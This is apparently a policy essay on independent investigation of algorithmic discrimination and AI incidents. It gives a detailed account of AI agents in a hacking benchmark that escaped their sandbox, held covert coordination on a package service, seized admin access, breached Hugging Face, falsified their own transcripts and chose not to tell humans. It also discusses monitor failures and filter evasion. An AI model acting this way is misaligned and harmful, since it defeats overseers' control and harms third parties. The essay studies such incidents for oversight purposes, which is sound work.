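The Dutch benefits office used a risk model to score childcare benefit applications, and officials checked the high scorers by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had unlawfully used applicants' second nationality. The tax office should have removed those records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority later fined it €2.75 million. The authority established what data had gone into the system, but not how much more often people of foreign origin were checked. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the "unprecedented injustice" of the affair, which brought down the government in 2021, but it didn't establish this either.

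The human rights institute did. It demanded data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018, two years before the scandal broke, and compared people of foreign and Dutch origin. The figures show how many times as often each measure affected people of foreign origin:

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selected by a rule for large benefit payments | 5.60 | 3.52 |
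| Investigated in a programme aimed at childcare agencies | 16.10 | Programme stopped |
| Labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The rule that selected large payments is the clearest example of a neutral criterion with an unequal effect, because Dutch childcare benefit is larger for families with lower incomes. Officials refused a personal repayment plan to families with the label in the last row, even if they couldn't afford to repay the full debt.

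The institute's staff worked at the tax office, using its laptops and software. The tax office checked their code but didn't see their interpretation of the results before publication. This arrangement protected private data, but the institute had to rely on the organisation it was investigating to hand over complete records. The study appeared in September 2022, 21 months after the first complaints.

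The study measured effects, so it didn't establish how much of the risk model's gap came from nationality and how much from other inputs. It also couldn't decide any parent's case. But it created a legal presumption of discrimination, so the tax office had to show, case by case, that it had acted lawfully. This helped the parents a lot, because they no longer had to prove something that only the office's records could show.

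### A lawsuit short of data: Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company that sells personnel software. He says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than others. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, reasoning that using Workday's system to screen people amounted to a single policy. More than 15,000 applicants have joined. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the ruling.

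In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the cost and complexity of the case made individual suits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

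The lawsuit against Workday involves plenty of applicants but lacks the right records. Workday has stated that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, though that total doesn't show how many the AI features had scored. On Workday's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the data handed over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case.

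Another of its arguments is weaker. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications end that way everywhere, and the suit attracted people who had been unlucky. A useful test would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at those 112 employers before and after each switched the feature on, using the other employers to account for changes in the job market. An investigation body could run this test if it could get the configuration dates and the applicants' ages. Comparing each employer with itself would also answer much of Workday's objection that every customer uses the software differently.

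A court may never need such a test, because an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without any ruling on whether it used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show this.

### Whether existing regulators are enough

The Apple Card inquiry is good evidence for the view that existing regulators can do this work. New York's regulator had its own statisticians, the complete data and legal power over the bank, and it examines other lenders for the same faults without waiting for a complaint. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue more generally in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that agencies may already have many of the powers they need but often lack information, staff and money.

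| Body | Whom it can act against | Technical capacity | Position of the software seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's financial regulator | Banks, insurers, credit reporting agencies | Own unit for lending statistics | The bank answers for its model |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Employers and employment agencies | Statisticians and economists | Disputed in Mobley |
| New York City, under its hiring-algorithm law | Employers and agencies that use the tools | Weak record of finding breaches | No direct duty |
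| Dutch data protection authority | Organisations that process personal data, including government | Staff for algorithms, with a heavy workload | Covered for its own data processing |

Oversight of automated decisions is weakest in hiring. The EEOC backed Mobley's case, but a 2025 executive order has since turned federal agencies away from enforcing disparate-impact liability, the theory on which his suit now depends. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms and can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation. In December 2025, the state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement found at least 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

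These powers may not cover the seller. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" being challenged, while an employer may know little about how the ranking works. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which settles who is liable there but doesn't help anyone find a fault in the seller's model. Someone who could compare one product across hundreds of customers would be best placed to find such a fault, but no regulator in the table has a clear duty to do that for hiring software.

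Regulators with wide powers can also run short of time. The Dutch authority's chairman said that algorithms and discrimination made up the bulk of its work in 2023, and that very little had changed in government since the benefits scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In Congress, Senator Markey has introduced an AI Civil Rights Act, which would let people sue over biased algorithms, and a bill for civil rights offices in federal agencies that use or oversee AI. Neither bill would create an independent investigator, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both as only introduced by February.

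### An accident board without an accident

Even if regulators fall short, an accident board may be the wrong remedy. Its methods suit single events such as crashes, which everyone agrees are bad, whereas biased decisions go on for years and people disagree about which gaps between groups are unfair. Announcing that a bank's model discriminated would also come close to delivering a verdict, which an accident board is supposed to avoid.

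Accident boards also look for patterns across many events. In 2006 the NTSB published a study of 55 air ambulance accidents over three years and concluded that the measures it proposed could have prevented 29 of them. Operators could follow looser rules when no patient was on board, and this mattered more across the whole set than it might have seemed in any one crash. The same method would suit an investigation of a hiring product that many employers use.

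The comparison is limited because an accident study can begin with existing files, while nobody opens a file when an algorithm ranks someone 400th. The body would need a legal power to demand data on ordinary operations before anyone has proved harm. The EU's reporting duty will cover breaches of fundamental rights, but it depends on the company noticing the problem first. Companies would reasonably worry about open-ended searches, so the law could require a preliminary sign of a disparity, such as results from a published bias audit or many complaints about one product.

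The worry about verdicts is easier to address. The body can publish the gap, how much of it each explanation accounts for, and which input or setting produces the rest. A court or regulator can then decide whether the unexplained part is unlawful. Choosing the explanations still takes judgement, as the Apple Card inquiry shows, but readers can check that judgement if they have the figures before and after each adjustment.

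## Investigating warning events at AI developers

An accident board's methods suit a break-in better than they suit a biased hiring system. Outsiders have probably examined the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 more closely than any other AI warning event, but no published inquiry has properly explained why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the first alarms.

### How the breach came to light

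Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, which it detected and analysed largely with its own AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. When it was published, OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

The trouble had started inside OpenAI two months earlier. The company described it in a technical report published in August and written with help from outside advisers. According to the report, agents in training runs began in May to leave notes for one another on an internal service that supplies software packages. Some also reached the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block access. An internal team noticed both problems at about the time they happened. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a group of agents using the package service as a message board,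 and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again by a different route. OpenAI concedes that the leaders of incident response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered, although their responders had come across it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also lists several signals that the company missed or did not act on.

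The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that developers use to test how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had seen the name of an OpenAI server in their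 own evidence. Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover this, and Hugging Face would have had to identify the culprit from its own logs.

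### Who investigated, and on what terms

| Investigators | Main evidence | Period | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, with outside forensic specialists | Traces the agents left, including about 17,600 actions | 9 to 13 July | The agents' reasoning and OpenAI's decisions |
| OpenAI, with the security company CrowdStrike | The company's own records | April to July | Why staff responded as they did |
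| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave. He and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the only one of the three inquiries whose investigators worked for neither company. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirms press accounts that three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and that the period they could examine ended on 13 July.

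OpenAI set that period, which began on 26 June, when agents first gained administrator control of the package service, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Some summaries, including *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), give the start as 7 July because virtually all the data came from that day or later. The investigators saw one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July.

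The two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the episode belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

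METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators could describe the limits on their work, and they state that the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, a concern that accident investigators rarely have with airlines. This worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

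The outside investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was sensible for containment, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test with easier problems or different instructions to see what changed.

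### What changed during the inquiry

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the whole board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the evidence was.

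OpenAI invited them back on 5 August. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages of all kinds. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

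The fuller evidence changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler cases. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a stage of a joint project belonged to an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others. A report based on the planned two days would have missed the falsified entries and misidentified the agent.

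The accepted account of the agents' motive also changed. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The transcripts showed that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated marker would fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that marker worked, although OpenAI was not using one. A victim could not have learned this from its own servers.

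The companies also revised their statements during these weeks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently. An investigation body should also publish dated corrections.

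The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the attacking agents. This reliance remained a weakness to the end of the investigation. In one case the model failed to describe a plainly deceptive act as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

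### Bad engineering or rogue agents

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, is one of the critics who see events like this as ordinary bad engineering. Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI gave thousands of agents access to one shared service, with a shared password, and turned off safeguards for the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the problem requires, so many agents had several days to work on an impossible task. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22% of the test. Security analysts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focus on gaps in monitoring and governance. A Hugging Face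 engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

The agents' reasoning is harder to fit into this view. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during it joined in quickly. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators calls the incident a "major warning shot". OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend, had failed as badly as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report.

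The early July rebuild is the most informative evidence. OpenAI fixed the engineering faults it had found, and agents got past the new barriers within about a day. Better isolation would have helped, because the rebuilt service was still shared, but fixing faults one at a time is a poor defence against agents that keep looking for more.

The two explanations may also combine. OpenAI writes that the agents that recreated the message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier, unintended board and internet access existed. A fault in the training environment may therefore have taught the model that such conduct worked, and the model then repeated it in a test. Nobody outside the company could check this, because the agreement with METR excluded training.

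An investigation body need not settle what to call an event before investigating it. The NTSB investigated the bolts missing from the Alaska Airlines jet even though they were the result of ordinary bad workmanship. The cause does affect the remedy. If only the test was at fault, the developer should rebuild it, but if the model learned a habit, the same habit might appear in a product. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. The METR investigators thought it likely that some of these safeguards would have blocked many of the actions, but they had no mandate to test this.

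The other incidents of 2026 also differ in cause. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, misconfigured tests let its agents reach real organisations. In the British institute's test, the access was deliberate. The false murder tip and the visa applications involved no break-in, since the agents used public forms. Anthropic has traced the tip to instructions that didn't forbid submitting such forms. Google's break-ins at three companies, and the incidents that Meta has disclosed, likewise happened during tests, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell a fault in the test from a tendency of the model.

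| Where the cause lies | Clearest example in 2026 | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A test that can reach real systems | Anthropic's three break-ins | Staff or contractors who build the test |
| Instructions that leave out a limit | The false tip in Philadelphia | Staff who write the tasks |
| Problems that have no permitted solution | The Hugging Face breach | The benchmark's maintainers |
| A habit learned in training | Probably the Hugging Face breach | The team that trains the model |
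| Alarms that nobody follows up | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Managers |

Several causes can apply to one event, as in the Hugging Face breach. A public body would have reason to name them all, because each leads to a recommendation for a different party. A developer writing about its own incident has less reason to dwell on the cause in the last row.

### Misuse by outsiders: the 2025 espionage campaign

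In dangerous misuse, a person directs the model, so the developer's test procedures are not in question. Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025, two months after it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The group used the tool to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. It misled the model about who was using it and what the work was for.

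Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation. It banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and informed the authorities. It estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims. Several security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. The estimate of the model's share, 80 to 90%, depends on what one counts. If a person spends an hour choosing a target and the model then issues a thousand commands, the model's share is nearly 100% by commands and much lower by importance. An investigator with the transcripts could publish the count and the method, so readers could compare this campaign with the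 next.

Transcripts alone would not be enough, however. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its successes and claimed to have credentials that did not work. Only the victims' logs can show which intrusions succeeded and what the attackers took. An independent body could collect logs from all the victims in return for a promise of anonymity, and match them with Anthropic's records. It could also ask other developers whether the same group had held accounts with them, which Anthropic had no power to find out. It would ask Anthropic when the first warning appeared, how many requests the model had refused, and how the operators had got their accounts.

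Nobody could interview the operators, and intelligence agencies might hold the best information about them and refuse to let the body publish it. Criminal inquiries would also compete for the same records. The NTSB gives up priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional crime may have caused a crash, but the board can continue its own investigation. An AI body would need a similar rule. It could still examine why the developer's safeguards had failed, because that doesn't depend on catching anyone.

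### What a public body could have added

No American law obliged OpenAI to give outsiders access, and California's officials concluded that the company did not even have to report the breach. The METR team received a nearly complete set of transcripts 26 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and only after showing that the earlier set was inadequate. A body with compulsory powers could have demanded a full set at the start, along with an explanation of how staff had selected the transcripts.

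It could also have resolved an apparent conflict in the published accounts. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI said the switch to a new package service on 6 July erased all the earlier messages, but OpenAI writes that it had preserved the old service's storage. Both may be true if the messages survive in a copy that the investigators never saw. Those messages would show how agents learned to cooperate in May and June, the most important period for preventing a repeat.

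A wider scope would also have covered the period after 13 July. On 19 July agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A different internal model, running in a separate test, regained administrator access to the package service with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI describes both events, but no outsider has verified its account. If one model can use what another left behind, investigators need to know how far such material had spread before the company removed it.

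Interviews would probably have added the most. The METR team spoke in some depth to nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and the data. An accident investigator would have interviewed the person on call on 27 June and whoever approved the restart on 7 July, and asked what they had been told, whether they could have stopped a test on their own authority, and whether anyone would have appreciated it if they had. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has promised clearer rules on who can pause a test. Its report does not explain how the old arrangements worked on those two days, and it describes a separate review of its response procedures as still under way.

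CrowdStrike may know more. But OpenAI writes that it retained such experts to assist its outside lawyers, and American companies often hire investigators this way partly to keep the findings confidential. A law creating an investigation body would have to specify whether the body could get the underlying facts from these investigators.

Because some of OpenAI's transcripts contained falsified entries, the body could also compare them with Hugging Face's logs, action by action, and look for actions that appear in only one. It could ask every developer that uses ExploitGym what its agents did with the impossible problems, and could recommend that the maintainers mark or remove those problems.

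METR has asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to root-cause investigations, ideally by independent researchers. These would examine what drove an agent's behaviour and how that arose in training. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. Comparing them would help show whether the Hugging Face breach reflected OpenAI's persistent research model or something common to the industry, but METR can investigate only where a company allows it.

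### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can act faster than any public body. On 19 July OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The METR team was on site nine days after the company realised what its agents had done, and both reports came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement. An agency could easily have spent those weeks negotiating over secrecy. OpenAI's engineers also already understood the systems, which an official would have had to learn during the emergency.

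The voluntary arrangement also produced better evidence than its critics might have expected. The outside investigators obtained over a thousand transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, though they read only selected parts themselves. OpenAI might have fought a government demand for these transcripts, since they could reveal how it trains its models. The investigators praised the staff's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. If a legal duty led companies to respond through lawyers instead of cooperating openly, the public could learn less.

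This is a good argument against putting a public body in charge of containment, but a weaker one against having it run the inquiry that follows. The NTSB already relies on the companies it investigates for technical help. An aircraft maker's engineers join the investigation as a party and help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis and decides what to publish. OpenAI's researchers could have had the same role. The weakness of the voluntary system is that the developer decides which incidents outsiders may examine, and for how long, and a company with more to hide than OpenAI had in August would be less likely to invite them.

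A public body would also have to pay for its own analysis. The $400,000 of model use that OpenAI donated covered six days' work on one incident, and OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold to let them get through the data. The body could use a rival's model to avoid relying on the developer under investigation, but OpenAI would be unlikely to agree to send its confidential transcripts to Anthropic. Running an openly available model on government computers would solve that problem, but the model would be less capable. The body would need those computers, and staff who had practised using them, before the next breach.

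## What a near miss can teach, and how it misleads

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 diverted to Dulles International Airport because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington's National Airport. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach 44 nautical miles out without giving the crew a minimum altitude. The captain concluded that they could descend directly to 1,800 feet, the height the chart showed for a point about six miles from the airport. The ground on the way to that point rose almost that high. The aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet in turbulence and hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

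Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), they descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out and landed safely. They noticed their error only when they reviewed the approach afterwards, and they reported it to their airline. That January the airline had begun letting pilots report incidents anonymously and had promised not to punish them.

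The airline took the report seriously. Its representative contacted the FAA's staff at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice reminding them to check the minimum altitudes, but TWA's crews did not get it.

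Those checks were reasonable, but they made the incident look like one crew's slip, when in fact pilots and controllers understood the clearance differently. Pilots believed that a controller guiding them by radar would not clear them until nothing lay in their way, while controllers believed that on a flight like this one the pilots had to avoid the ground themselves. Showing the chart to more pilots could not reveal that disagreement. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that crews might misread the words "cleared for the approach". Half an hour before the crash, another crew approaching Dulles received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

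An independent investigator could probably have found most of this in October 1974, before anyone had died. But the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet for fear of punishment. NASA's reporting system later filled this gap.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators elsewhere needed clearer instructions, but the company did not send them out. In March 1979 much the same sequence melted part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

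### Calculating how close an event came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has a programme for estimating how close near misses come to disaster, which for the NRC means damage to the reactor core. A review group recommended the programme in 1978 and the NRC started it in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts look for *precursors*, events that complete part of a known path to disaster, and estimate the chance that the rest of the path would follow.

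Nuclear plant operators must report certain events and faults, and reviewers drop about 85% of the reports at a first screening. An analyst may assess each of the others with a computer model of that plant, which contains the known sequences of failures that lead to core damage and a probability of failure for each pump, valve and generator. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual probability and recalculates. The result is the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. The plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a precursor before the NRC publishes it, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

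If an event that could start an accident occurs, such as a loss of outside electricity, the analyst calculates the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Either can count even if nobody did anything wrong.

| NRC category | Chance of core damage | Events, 2015 to 2024 |
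|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 | 74 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | 0 |

Each row includes the events in the rows below it. Some plants have a higher threshold for events that could start an accident, so that routine shutdowns don't take up analysts' time.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that the NRC received 165 reports in 2024 and studied 24 of them closely. Nine were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported this way. That March, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, which was below that plant's threshold for a precursor. They did count a failed gasket on a backup generator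 at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, because the fault had lasted 195 days. Its risk was between 1 and 10 in a million, so the two events were about equally dangerous.

Over the decade, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In both, the plant had lost its outside electricity. The number of near misses is therefore a poor measure of danger unless each one is also weighted by its risk.

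The last significant precursor was at Davis-Besse again, in 2002. Inspectors had found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant had weaknesses in its emergency pumps and in the screen that protects their water supply. The NRC judged the faults together and put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. It looks for such overlaps. For example, if a backup generator fails a monthly test, its analysts check whether the other generator was out for maintenance during the previous month.

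### A worked example, and what AI lacks

The same arithmetic would apply to an AI agent, although the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and starts to attack a hospital's computers. Three barriers remain:

- A filter on the agent's commands, which fails to stop such an attack with a chance of 0.1.
- A second AI model that watches the agent and can shut it down, which fails with a chance of 0.2.
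- The hospital's own defences, which fail with a chance of 0.05.

If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

Each escape then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster. With twelve escapes a year, the expected number of disasters is 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 a year, or about one every 83 years.

But suppose the company built the filter and the watching model from the same underlying model, so that any command that gets past the filter also gets past the watcher. The second barrier then adds nothing, because it always fails when the first one does:

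0.1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.005

With twelve escapes a year, we should now expect 0.06 disasters a year, or about one every 17 years. The risk is five times as high as before, although neither barrier has become worse by itself. An investigator who recorded only that three barriers remained would miss the increase.

An investigation body could not yet do this calculation reliably for a real AI event, partly because people do not agree on the path to disaster. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on what leads to core damage, while AI researchers worry about engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and agents that escape human control, each with its own barriers. Some researchers doubt that parts of these paths are possible. Cyberattacks are probably the easiest place to start, because security specialists already describe intrusions as a series of steps.

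Nobody has measured the barriers well, either. Nuclear plants test their backup generators every month, and the industry has decades of results. AI developers test their filters, but an agent can keep trying until something works. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the three failure chances in the example could be three times higher or lower, the estimate for twelve escapes ranges from 0.0004 to 0.32 disasters a year, which is too wide to be much use.

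A near miss can also mislead because AI systems change quickly. A reactor may run for decades with broadly the same equipment, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may get past a barrier that stopped the old one.

Even the nuclear models are incomplete. The NRC began routinely including earthquakes in its analyses of faulty equipment only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. In 2024 most of its plant models still left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to estimate those risks separately.

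An AI investigation body could learn from a near miss without calculating how likely a disaster was. It could list the safeguards that remained, identify the one that stopped the event, and check whether any of the others depended on the same model, password or person. It could also record which safeguards were switched off at the time. If it found that two safeguards would have failed together, engineers could work on fixing that even if nobody knew how likely the joint failure was.

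### Finding a path nobody had listed

Precursor analysis works only for accident paths already in the risk model. Hunter reports that the NRC's review of the decade to 2024 found no new ways for components to fail. The precursors it examined mostly helped to measure known dangers. In AI, by contrast, a near miss is of little use for estimating the probability of an accident, but it may reveal a route to one that the developer had not thought to guard.

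The false identities in the British institute's test are an example, because someone who had planned only for technical break-ins might have had no safeguard against them. The message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a package service is another. Wei and Heim expect more such surprises, because models can show unexpected abilities after release and so produce kinds of incident that nobody anticipated.

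One case with good evidence is enough to prove that a path to harm exists. Investigators don't need to know whether agents use false identities once in a hundred runs or once in a million before they warn other open-source projects. This is a strong reason to investigate near misses even when the harm was trivial. It is also a reason to stop once the path is clear, because a tenth full investigation of the same method would add much less than the first.

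A path to harm found in one test may not work in practice. Testers often give agents more time and impose fewer safeguards than customers would, and the agent may depend on both. An investigator with access to the model could restore the safeguards one at a time to see which one blocks the path.

### How people mistake luck for safety

A near miss can also make people less careful. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on this with students and with NASA staff and contractors. In the first, participants rated the manager of a space project that succeeded, failed, or nearly failed but was saved by luck. The manager's decisions were the same each time. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

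In a later experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover in weather that could wreck its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on how often such driving caused failures, but one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group felt the risk was lower and was more willing to drive. The near miss didn't justify this, since they already had the failure data.

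The missions were imaginary and nobody in the experiment could lose a spacecraft or a job, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size inside a real company.

Real managers seldom know the true failure rate, so they can reasonably learn something from a near miss, but they can also learn too much from it. NASA's handling of the space shuttle before the loss of Columbia is a well-known example. The shuttle's design rules said that debris from the fuel tank must not hit the spacecraft, but insulating foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which investigators had pictures. On six flights before Columbia's last, foam had come off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp. The shuttle came home each time, and managers came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights.

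The sixth of those losses was in October 2002, when foam dented a ring on one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but let two more missions launch before it was due, the second of which was Columbia's. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia launched, a piece of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

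Six safe returns were very weak evidence. If each loss of foam from the ramp had carried a one in three chance of destroying the shuttle, six in a row would still have ended safely about 9% of the time:

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09

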